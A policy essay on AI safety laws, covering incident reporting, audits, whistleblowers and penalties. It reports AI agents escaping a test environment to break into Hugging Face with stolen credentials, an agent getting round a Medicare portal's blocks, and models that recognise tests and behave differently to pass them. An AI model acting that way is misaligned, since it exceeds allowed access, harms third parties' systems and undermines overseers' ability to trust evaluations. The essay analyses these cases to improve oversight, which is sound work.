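In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge was voluntary, but SB 53 would allow the same change to a framework it covers. The Act requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can replace it with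 a worse one if it publishes the new text and its reasons on time.

There are good reasons to let companies revise their plans. Companies would make fewer commitments if they could never loosen them, and some early commitments will turn out to focus on the wrong things. But legislators could require a developer to publish any change that weakens its plan before the change takes effect, which would give officials and watchdogs time to object. Vaguely worded plans would still be a problem, even for the independent auditors that Illinois will require.

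### What counts as a critical safety incident

The legislature itself defined which incidents must be reported. The Act's definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four clauses, and the first three apply only after someone has been harmed or property has been damaged.

**Stolen or altered weights.** Under this clause, a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have nothing to report until the theft led to injury or death. Even then, it might not be able to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

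The Act's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage apply to incidents reported as harm from a catastrophic risk, so on the natural reading an attack that killed 30 people would not qualify. An event large enough to qualify would usually be in the news before the developer reported it, but the report might still reveal the model's part in it.

The loss-of-control clause has a much lower threshold, since a single bodily injury is enough. But the Act doesn't define loss of control, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) can escape its developer's control and break into other companies' systems without physically injuring anyone.

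**Deception.** Only this clause can apply before any harm occurs. It does not cover a model that deceives a customer rather than its developer, or one that breaks through a barrier without deceiving anyone. It also applies only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the developer must estimate what one episode shows about the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

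The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies incidents, but the Act sets no minimum standard for how thorough that process must be.

Critics have also complained that the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage (CalMatters, 2025). Two incidents in the summer of 2026 revealed a gap even among the risks legislators had chosen to cover, which include cyberattacks by AI models and models that escape control.

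### Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in what it believed was an isolated environment. Its agents escaped onto the internet and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

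The other intrusion happened earlier but became known later. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

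| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| The victim learned of it | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September; staff saw it on 11 September |
| OpenAI's part became public | 21 July | Late September |

The Hugging Face dates before 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and *Fortune*'s coverage. They show that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion, which it did through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy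 officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage approaching $1 billion from either incident, so the first three clauses of SB 53's reporting rule don't apply, and only the clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report them. Australian ministers said the agent in the Medicare case found a way around the portal's blocks. Those blocks were the Australian government's controls, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI.

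The Hugging Face case is closer. The agents escaped OpenAI's own controls. They were taking a cybersecurity test, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't clearly apply. The Act also lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe. But escaping isn't the same as deceiving, and someone would have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a disaster large enough to meet the Act's threshold.

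California took the narrow view and said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). When the state later sued OpenAI over the incident, it relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack although SB 53 did not require it to. Incident reports to the state are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether OpenAI also sent California one about either incident.

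Even a wider definition would have helped Australia only indirectly. If the Medicare intrusion had been reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the owner of a system that a model breaks into. A duty to notify victims would let them fix the vulnerability and check what the intruder took.

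OpenAI has since become faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in training in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is some evidence that embarrassment can change conduct without a specific legal duty, though it is weaker evidence about what a less closely watched company would do.

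In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the Act. Under the wording quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, developers would have to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would address a weakness, since a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. But the quoted wording concerns monitoring, so unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another Hugging Face attack and still have no duty to report it.

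### Models used only inside the company

The Medicare agent ran on an unreleased model, and so did some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a transparency report, its main public document, only when a developer makes a model available for third parties to use, so a developer can run a model internally for months without publishing a report. During that time, the state relies on confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the Act doesn't say what these should contain.

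Internal use matters partly because developers now employ models to write code, generate training data and help build the next model. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could insert flaws into the company's software or corrupt the training of its successor. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies the information that developers should give about such uses. They propose four categories:

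- capabilities, including how the internal model differs from public ones and how it scores on tests of AI research skill
- usage, including the tasks it performs, how long it works without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- safeguards, including how the developer monitors the model and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring
- governance, including who has access, which uses the company forbids and what it does about worrying behaviour

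Developers have reasons to object to disclosing these details, which could reveal research plans to rivals. News that one company had shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research could lead others to do the same. A description of the monitoring could also help an attacker, or the model itself, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries, sometimes after a short delay, and giving the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted third parties. They suggest that developers refresh test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that a regulator may still dislike what it learns, though letting regulators judge what developers are doing is arguably the purpose of disclosure.

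Their definition covers models that perform "privileged" work, such as AI research, maintaining infrastructure or evaluating other models. It does not clearly cover the agents in either intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were themselves being evaluated, and the Medicare agent was looking up health statistics. A duty to disclose internal use should therefore also cover models in training and testing, especially if they run without the safeguards of the public versions and can reach the internet.

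### Flexible duties or precise ones

The argument for flexible disclosure duties is that AI changes quickly. Singer and colleagues point out that frontier developers have much of the relevant expertise. They support letting companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while government bodies verify the claims. A precise list of tests would soon be out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend two tests of research and software engineering skill, but note that the most capable models may already score close to the maximum. If a statute named these tests, companies might soon be reporting scores that no longer distinguish one model from another.

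The opposing argument is that nobody can enforce a duty if the company decides what it means. The Codex dispute supports this, and so does California's experience with privacy notices. The state did not standardise the notices, and a source cited by Shen and colleagues calls the result "functionally useless". Shen and colleagues recommend a clear purpose and a common format, as in the EU's template for summaries of training data. Companies sometimes want precision too. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory incident disclosure because it would set "clear expectations", and that the company had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary action. OpenAI has an interest in saying this after a scandal, but its delay is consistent with his account that it was unsure when to disclose.

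A rule can be precise and still work badly. SB 53 sets exact thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which helped put the Hugging Face attack outside the law. A very broad trigger could instead produce too many reports. Shen and colleagues note that after American law required food labels to declare sesame, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, since they were less likely to face a penalty for over-reporting. AI developers might likewise report every minor irregularity. According to California's complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, OpenAI alone told the state's Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An office with few technical staff could struggle to find the serious cases among so many reports.

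Legislators can combine the two approaches by letting developers choose their tests and safeguards, because knowledge about these changes fast, while defining reportable events precisely. For example, the law might require a report whenever a model enters a third party's non-public system without permission. That rule would have covered both intrusions, and a developer could apply it without waiting for an injury or estimating catastrophic risk. Some reports would be trivial, so the law could require a short notice first and a full account only for serious cases. This also answers OpenAI's argument that it needed time to establish the facts.

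Any precise trigger will need updating, so it matters who can change it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to revise the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but it can't use that power to add new kinds of incident to California's definition. Widening the definition would probably take another act of the legislature. New York's office has more flexibility because it can write its own rules.

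## How can an overseer check what a developer reports?

When a frontier developer files a safety report, it keeps nearly all the evidence, including the test records, the logs of its models' behaviour and the models themselves. The authority has only the report. An alarming result can also hurt the developer by delaying a release, putting off customers or helping someone who is suing the company. The developer can produce a flattering report without lying. A team might stop testing once the numbers look acceptable, or settle every doubtful case in the company's favour, and sincerely believe the result.

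All three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban deters only developers that expect to be caught. An overseer therefore needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. The overseer can get some from its own inspectors, outside auditors, the developer's employees and people harmed by a model.

### Official inspection and testing

A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for business. With enough access, officials can repeat the developer's tests, run others it left out and compare the results with its report. The European Commission can demand this access, but the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI need the developer's consent, so a company that expects a bad result can refuse. Testing a model also reveals little about what the company's managers did, such as whether they overruled a warning. To learn that, officials would have to read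 internal documents and talk to staff.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines when governments conduct audits themselves and when they leave them to private firms. It compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, covering aircraft, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, large online platforms and three kinds of cybersecurity. For each regime, it looks at who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

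Public bodies tended to do more of this work under four conditions:

- a failure could badly harm people outside the company
- the risks were uncertain
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the evidence was sensitive, for example because it could help an attacker

Officials were also more involved in industries with few firms, where they have fewer audits to do. In aviation and in cybersecurity for nuclear plants, officials take part in all three tasks. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and officials only supervise the auditors.

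Stein and colleagues think frontier AI may meet all four conditions, at least for some tests. They want public bodies to take part directly in tests that examine a model's internal workings or involve dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. Under public supervision, private firms could check a developer's management and much of its security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. For its share of the work, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff.

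The study describes who carries out audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Its authors assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry. Some of their measures are also crude. They judged how uncertain an industry's risks are partly by the length of its technical standards, and calculated the AI market's concentration from assumed shares for six firms. The nine cases are therefore better evidence of how governments have divided the work than of how they should. Evidence on whether private auditors tell the truth comes from an experiment in India.

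### The Gujarat experiment

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

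| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Engineers from independent colleges, who repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

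A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Auditors were ordinarily paid less than that, so many were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat some of the ordinary auditors' readings, without warning those auditors. The ordinary auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% of plants over it. The auditors had also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

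The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the reformed rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed group placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the reformed group polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

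The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to plants slightly over the limit. Better verification changed conduct only where the regulator was already willing to impose a serious penalty.

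The pollution estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to about 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. About a fifth of the plants in each group filed no audit report in either year. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors.

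The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped on its own, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money and report as before.

### Auditors for AI developers

Illinois's audit resembles Gujarat's ordinary system more than the reformed one. A large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act forbids the developer to tie the fee to the result, which prevents the most obvious kind of pressure. But an auditor who delivers a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. Gujarat had safeguards on paper too. Its auditors had to renew their certificates every two years,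 could not audit the same plant for more than three years running and could lose their licence for a false report.

AI auditors might be more honest than Gujarat's, because a few large firms with reputations to protect have more to lose than a small firm selling cheap reports. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated audit market, but they cite recent American history as evidence that it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. The small number of frontier developers could also make auditors less honest, because an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its market.

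A harder difference to overcome is that a pollution reading has a right answer, so two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. An Illinois auditor has to decide whether a developer has complied with its own safety framework, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree about a vague promise. A second audit would not show which of them was wrong. Officials could still repeat the more factual parts of an audit, such as by rerunning a sample of the tests on the same version of the model or checking the logs for evidence that the developer did the monitoring it claims.

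California has chosen voluntary outside assessment of AI. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly says the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have started late to give a young auditing industry time to grow. On 9 September 2026, the governor approved another law, which sets up a scheme for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says the scheme is voluntary, the state's Government Operations Agency will direct it, and the organisations must have appropriate expertise. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write the assessment standards, according to the California State Assembly.

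The governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. The version analysed by the California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization (2025) applied the minimum standards to AI audits under any state statute. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but it doesn't give developers a reason to hire strict ones.

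In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator can examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the developer's safety framework, under access rules in the Act | The emergency agency and the Attorney General get the full report; the public gets a redacted summary |
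| California SB 813, with AB 1405's registry | The developer, if it decides to take part | Presumably the developer | Whatever the developer accepts by taking part | Depends on the terms of the scheme |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No one can enter without the developer's consent | No law settles this | Whatever access the developer grants | No law requires publication |

The entries on access and reporting in Illinois come from BillTrack50's *IL SB0315* and the National Law Review. Illinois's scheme is the only one of the three that a developer can't decline, and the only one that guarantees officials a full report. But its auditors look back over a year, so they may find a problem long after the model's release.

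An embedded evaluator could see a decision while managers can still change it. But someone who spends months alongside a company's staff may come to see things as they do. Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, suggested that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives can at least reduce this bias. However, a developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually end the arrangement, and the evaluators will know this.

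A state could borrow more from the Gujarat reform without much new administration. Officials could assign each large developer an auditor from a registry like California's, set the fee, collect it from the developer and have government testers repeat a sample of the auditor's work. New York's new office can already charge its running costs to large developers. Randomly reassigning auditors every year would be wasteful because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings for this reason. The main obstacle may be a shortage of qualified people who don't already depend on a frontier developer for income.

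### Employees who report problems

An employee can reveal things that no test of the finished model would show. A researcher may know that the team dropped a test after a bad early result, or that a manager approved a release over a written objection. But employees may see only their own team's work, misjudge what they see or have a grievance. They also can't report an incident that no one at the company has noticed. OpenAI, for example, didn't notice for weeks that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

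Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who reported a danger. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 rewrote dozens of lines, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final text covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out most ordinary staff, as well as contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The expert panel that advised the governor had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties.

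Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He thought some people would use the protection unfairly if too many had it. Companies have legitimate secrets, but the Act already restricts who may receive a protected report, and the California Legislature exempted these reports from the public records law. Those limits address much of the worry about leaks without restricting who may speak.

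The San Francisco Public Press also argues that employees are protected only if someone has already been harmed or if they correctly predict a catastrophe. That reading seems too strict, because the Act also protects employees who report that the developer has violated it. The newspaper's own comparison of whistleblower laws lists legal violations among the things an employee may report. A safety engineer who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report it without waiting for an injury.

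Staff outside the safety teams also have more protection than the definition suggests. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California already protected employees who report violations of law, so any employee who reports a breach of the Act is protected. SB 53 adds protection for reporting catastrophic risks that may not involve any violation. The late amendments therefore matter most for contractors and for employees outside the safety teams who see something dangerous but lawful. A good deal of dangerous conduct could be lawful, because SB 53 leaves so much to each developer's own framework.

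Other laws cover more people. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal law protects any employee or contractor in the aviation, car and rail industries who reports a safety hazard. New York relies on existing state law to protect AI employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Even a protected employee takes a considerable risk. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises SB 53 for its lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts that its ambiguities will make lawsuits long and expensive. Employees in the industry also often hold shares in their company, which adds to the risk. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff could lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement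 not to criticise the company. SB 53 doesn't deal with such losses, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

The Act requires internal reporting procedures and notices that tell employees about their rights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). More people may speak up if they can report internally, since that takes less courage than writing to the Attorney General. But if managers ignore the report, state officials may never learn of it.

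Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that public safety shouldn't depend on individuals willing to risk their livelihoods, and that outside evaluators are better placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives. Whether evaluators avoid those incentives depends on who hires them. An auditor who wants the developer to renew its contract also has a conflict of interest, and is less likely than an employee to have heard internal arguments about whether to release a model.

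### People harmed by a model

Victims of an incident hold evidence that the developer never had. Hugging Face saw the July 2026 attack on its servers and announced it before OpenAI knew it had played a part. Once a victim has announced an incident, the developer can't quietly leave it out of its reports.

This check works only after harm has occurred, and only if the victim notices it. The Australian agency in the Medicare case did not notice. Victims may also be unable to tell which model or company was behind an attack. They cannot see a theft of model weights or a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet, and these are among the risks that worry legislators most.

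A victim who sues may learn more, since a court may order the developer to hand over internal documents. Victims can't sue for SB 53's penalty, so they need another legal ground, such as negligence. It would be cheaper for officials to collect complaints from victims and compare them with developers' incident reports. A developer with many complaints but few reports would be a good candidate for inspection.

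### When the model behaves differently under test

An honest auditor with full access can still get the wrong answer if the model recognises the test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. During a test, a model might hide a dangerous skill or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use. The auditor would then truthfully report a misleading result, and a better system for choosing and paying auditors would not help.

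Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could have run their pollution controls properly on that day only. Regulators can deal with this by arriving unannounced. It's harder to test an AI model unannounced, because the test itself may contain clues that it is a test, such as an artificial task or a computer system with no real users.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that a test catches 90% of dangerous models and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous:

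(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test catches only 45% of them, and the chance that a model is dangerous despite passing rises to almost 6%:

(0.1 × 0.55) ÷ (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) ≈ 0.058.

These figures are invented, but they show why passing a test is weaker evidence when models can recognise tests. Repeating the test will not help much if the model recognises it every time.

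Testers can make their tests more realistic. They can also search records of what the model did in ordinary work, as OpenAI did to find the Medicare intrusion. Such records show real behaviour, but testers have to know what to look for, and the model may already have caused harm by the time they look.

Rost compares six oversight arrangements, from COMPAS, which American courts use in sentencing to predict reoffending, to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. He orders them by how far the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. COMPAS predicts reoffending no better than untrained volunteers do. Outsiders can't check it because its method is a trade secret, so forcing the company to disclose the method would solve most of the problem. Rost argues that disclosure stops working with the most capable models. Such a model may manipulate its own evaluation or be part of the oversight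 process itself, and even full access to its weights and training logs doesn't resolve this. His argument assumes that an overseer must be able to evaluate independently what it oversees.

Rost acknowledges that his comparison can't establish the cause, because the arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the newest and weakest. Voluntary commitments might fail because they are voluntary, however capable the models are. He rated all the cases himself, using a framework he developed, and offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

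Overseers often check results without being able to do the work themselves. A pollution inspector can measure a dye factory's emissions without knowing how to run the factory, and someone may be able to check a mathematical proof they could never have found. Checking results works less well when the harm is delayed or hidden, as when a model inserts a subtle flaw into its successor. A model also doesn't need to be more capable than its overseer to recognise a test, because a clumsy test can be easy to spot.

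Much of what outsiders currently can't see is ordinary company information, such as raw test records, logs of internal use and minutes of release decisions. The law could give an inspector access to all of it. The inspector would not learn everything about a model that behaves differently when tested, but would learn whether the developer had seen warning signs and left them out of its report.

Rost also finds that good institutional design matters more for the ability to correct or halt a system than for some other aspects of oversight. An official who can't follow a model's reasoning may still be able to order its developer to withdraw it. To do so in time, the official needs grounds to act that don't require understanding the model, such as an unexplained intrusion or a developer's refusal to show its logs.

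## What powers, staff and penalties does enforcement need?

In Gujarat, honest audits led only the dirtiest plants to pollute less, because the regulator rarely punished the others. Similarly, if officials discover that an AI developer has broken its own safety framework, the consequences will partly determine whether it does so again.

### When does a penalty deter?

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that potential offenders compare what they would gain from an offence with the punishment, weighted by the chance of receiving it. On this view, a company that weighs only cost complies with a rule when

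C < p × F + R.

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that an authority catches the company and makes it pay, F is the penalty and R is the loss of reputation the company expects.

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could save $5 million by skipping a safety test that its framework promises. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which the developer takes in about every 13 minutes. Even if it were certain to pay the penalty, it would come out $4 million ahead. The penalty alone can't deter the breach, but it could make the difference if the developer also expected to lose more than $4 million through damage to its reputation.

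The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for the same company. The breach stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying that amount exceeds

5 million ÷ 1,200 million ≈ 0.4%,

or about one in 240.

The European fine is a weaker deterrent than this suggests, because the typical fine is below the maximum and p depends on several steps all succeeding. Suppose the authority notices half of all breaches, opens a case on one in ten of those and wins half its cases. The chance of a penalty is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5%. If the authority usually fines companies a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine is 2.5% of $120 million, or $3 million, and the breach is profitable again. These figures are invented, but they show how even a very large maximum fine can fail to deter breaches when the authority has few staff.

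An American prosecutor can raise the total penalty by proving several violations. In California, a developer certain to be penalized for six violations would pay $6 million. If it had only a 10% chance of paying, the state would need to prove more than 50 violations for the expected penalty to exceed $5 million. New York's penalties rise faster because it can charge up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so three violations would cost up to $7 million.

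The model leaves out the time a developer saves by cutting a test, which may matter more than the money saved. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in over $3 billion a month, and releasing an AI model a month before its rivals could be worth far more than $5 million. The model also leaves out delay. Fines may arrive years later, after the manager who skipped the test has collected a bonus and left. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine due in five years is equivalent to about $745 million today.

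Companies can also break a rule without deciding to, for example when nobody notices that an agent has entered someone else's computer. A bigger fine helps only if it persuades the company to look harder for such cases. It could make the company look less hard if the company can be punished for failing to report what it finds.

People and companies also obey laws because they think they should. A small fine can weaken this motive by making a breach seem acceptable as long as one pays for it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled at those six and did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine. Companies may not respond as parents do, but an executive could easily see a $1 million penalty as the price of a breach.

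If a catastrophe does more damage than a company is worth, no fine the company can pay will match the harm. A penalty for skipping a test or hiding a result can come before the disaster, while the company can still pay. This is a good reason to penalise breaches of safety duties as well as the damage they cause.

### What happened when audits became certain

*Monitoring Corruption* (Benjamin Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that raised the chance of inspection in Indonesia. It covered 608 villages that were each about to build a road under a national development programme. The government's audit agency normally inspected about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before they started building that the agency would definitely audit them.

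Olken measured theft by comparing what villages said they had spent with what the roads should have cost. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and researchers collected local prices and wages. Some material is lost on any construction job, so the team also built short test roads to measure normal losses.

Where an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19% of the cost. This is strong evidence that officials steal less when they expect an inspection. But theft fell by less than a third, even though the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold.

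One likely reason is that officials could still escape punishment even when they were certain to be audited. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as missing paperwork, which would have been hard to prosecute. Officials also seem to have found another way to benefit from the projects, since more of their relatives got jobs on audited roads. In a separate test, Olken invited more villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money, but this made little difference on average.

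A later experiment in Gujarat also found that inspections alone have limited effects. Duflo and colleagues reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly when the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. They attribute this to the random assignment, because inspectors left to choose would have visited the likely worst offenders.

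Both experiments suggest that examining every developer every quarter would help an AI authority less than the number of visits implies. The authority would do better if its inspectors knew where to look and if their findings could support a penalty. An Indonesian auditor could compare receipts with the road itself, but an official reading a developer's risk summary has nothing similar to check it against unless the law gives access to test records or the model.

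### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The closest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

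In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

It is tempting to conclude that more than nine in ten employers broke the law, but the study can't show this. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the department's rules read those words narrowly. A tool counts if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor or can override a human's conclusion. An employer that posts nothing may therefore be in any of three positions:

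- it doesn't use such a tool
- it uses one but has concluded that its recruiters keep enough discretion to put the tool outside the law
- it uses a tool that the law covers and has ignored its duty

When there is no document, only the employer knows whether it complied or broke the rules. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The agency that enforces New York City's Local Law 144 did little to check whether companies were complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the agency had received only two complaints about automated employment decision tools in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city's information line also failed to properly direct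 three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. The auditors criticised the agency for not using the technical expertise of the city's technology office.

The 17 cases are only potential violations, because the Comptroller's staff couldn't see inside every company's hiring process either. Even so, the gap between one and 17 shows how much the number of violations found depends on who checks.

The poor results may have less to do with the low fines than with the tiny chance of being fined at all. The law sets penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that broke the law every day for a year could owe over $500,000. But the department relied mostly on complaints, and a candidate rejected by software seldom knows that software was involved and so has little reason to complain.

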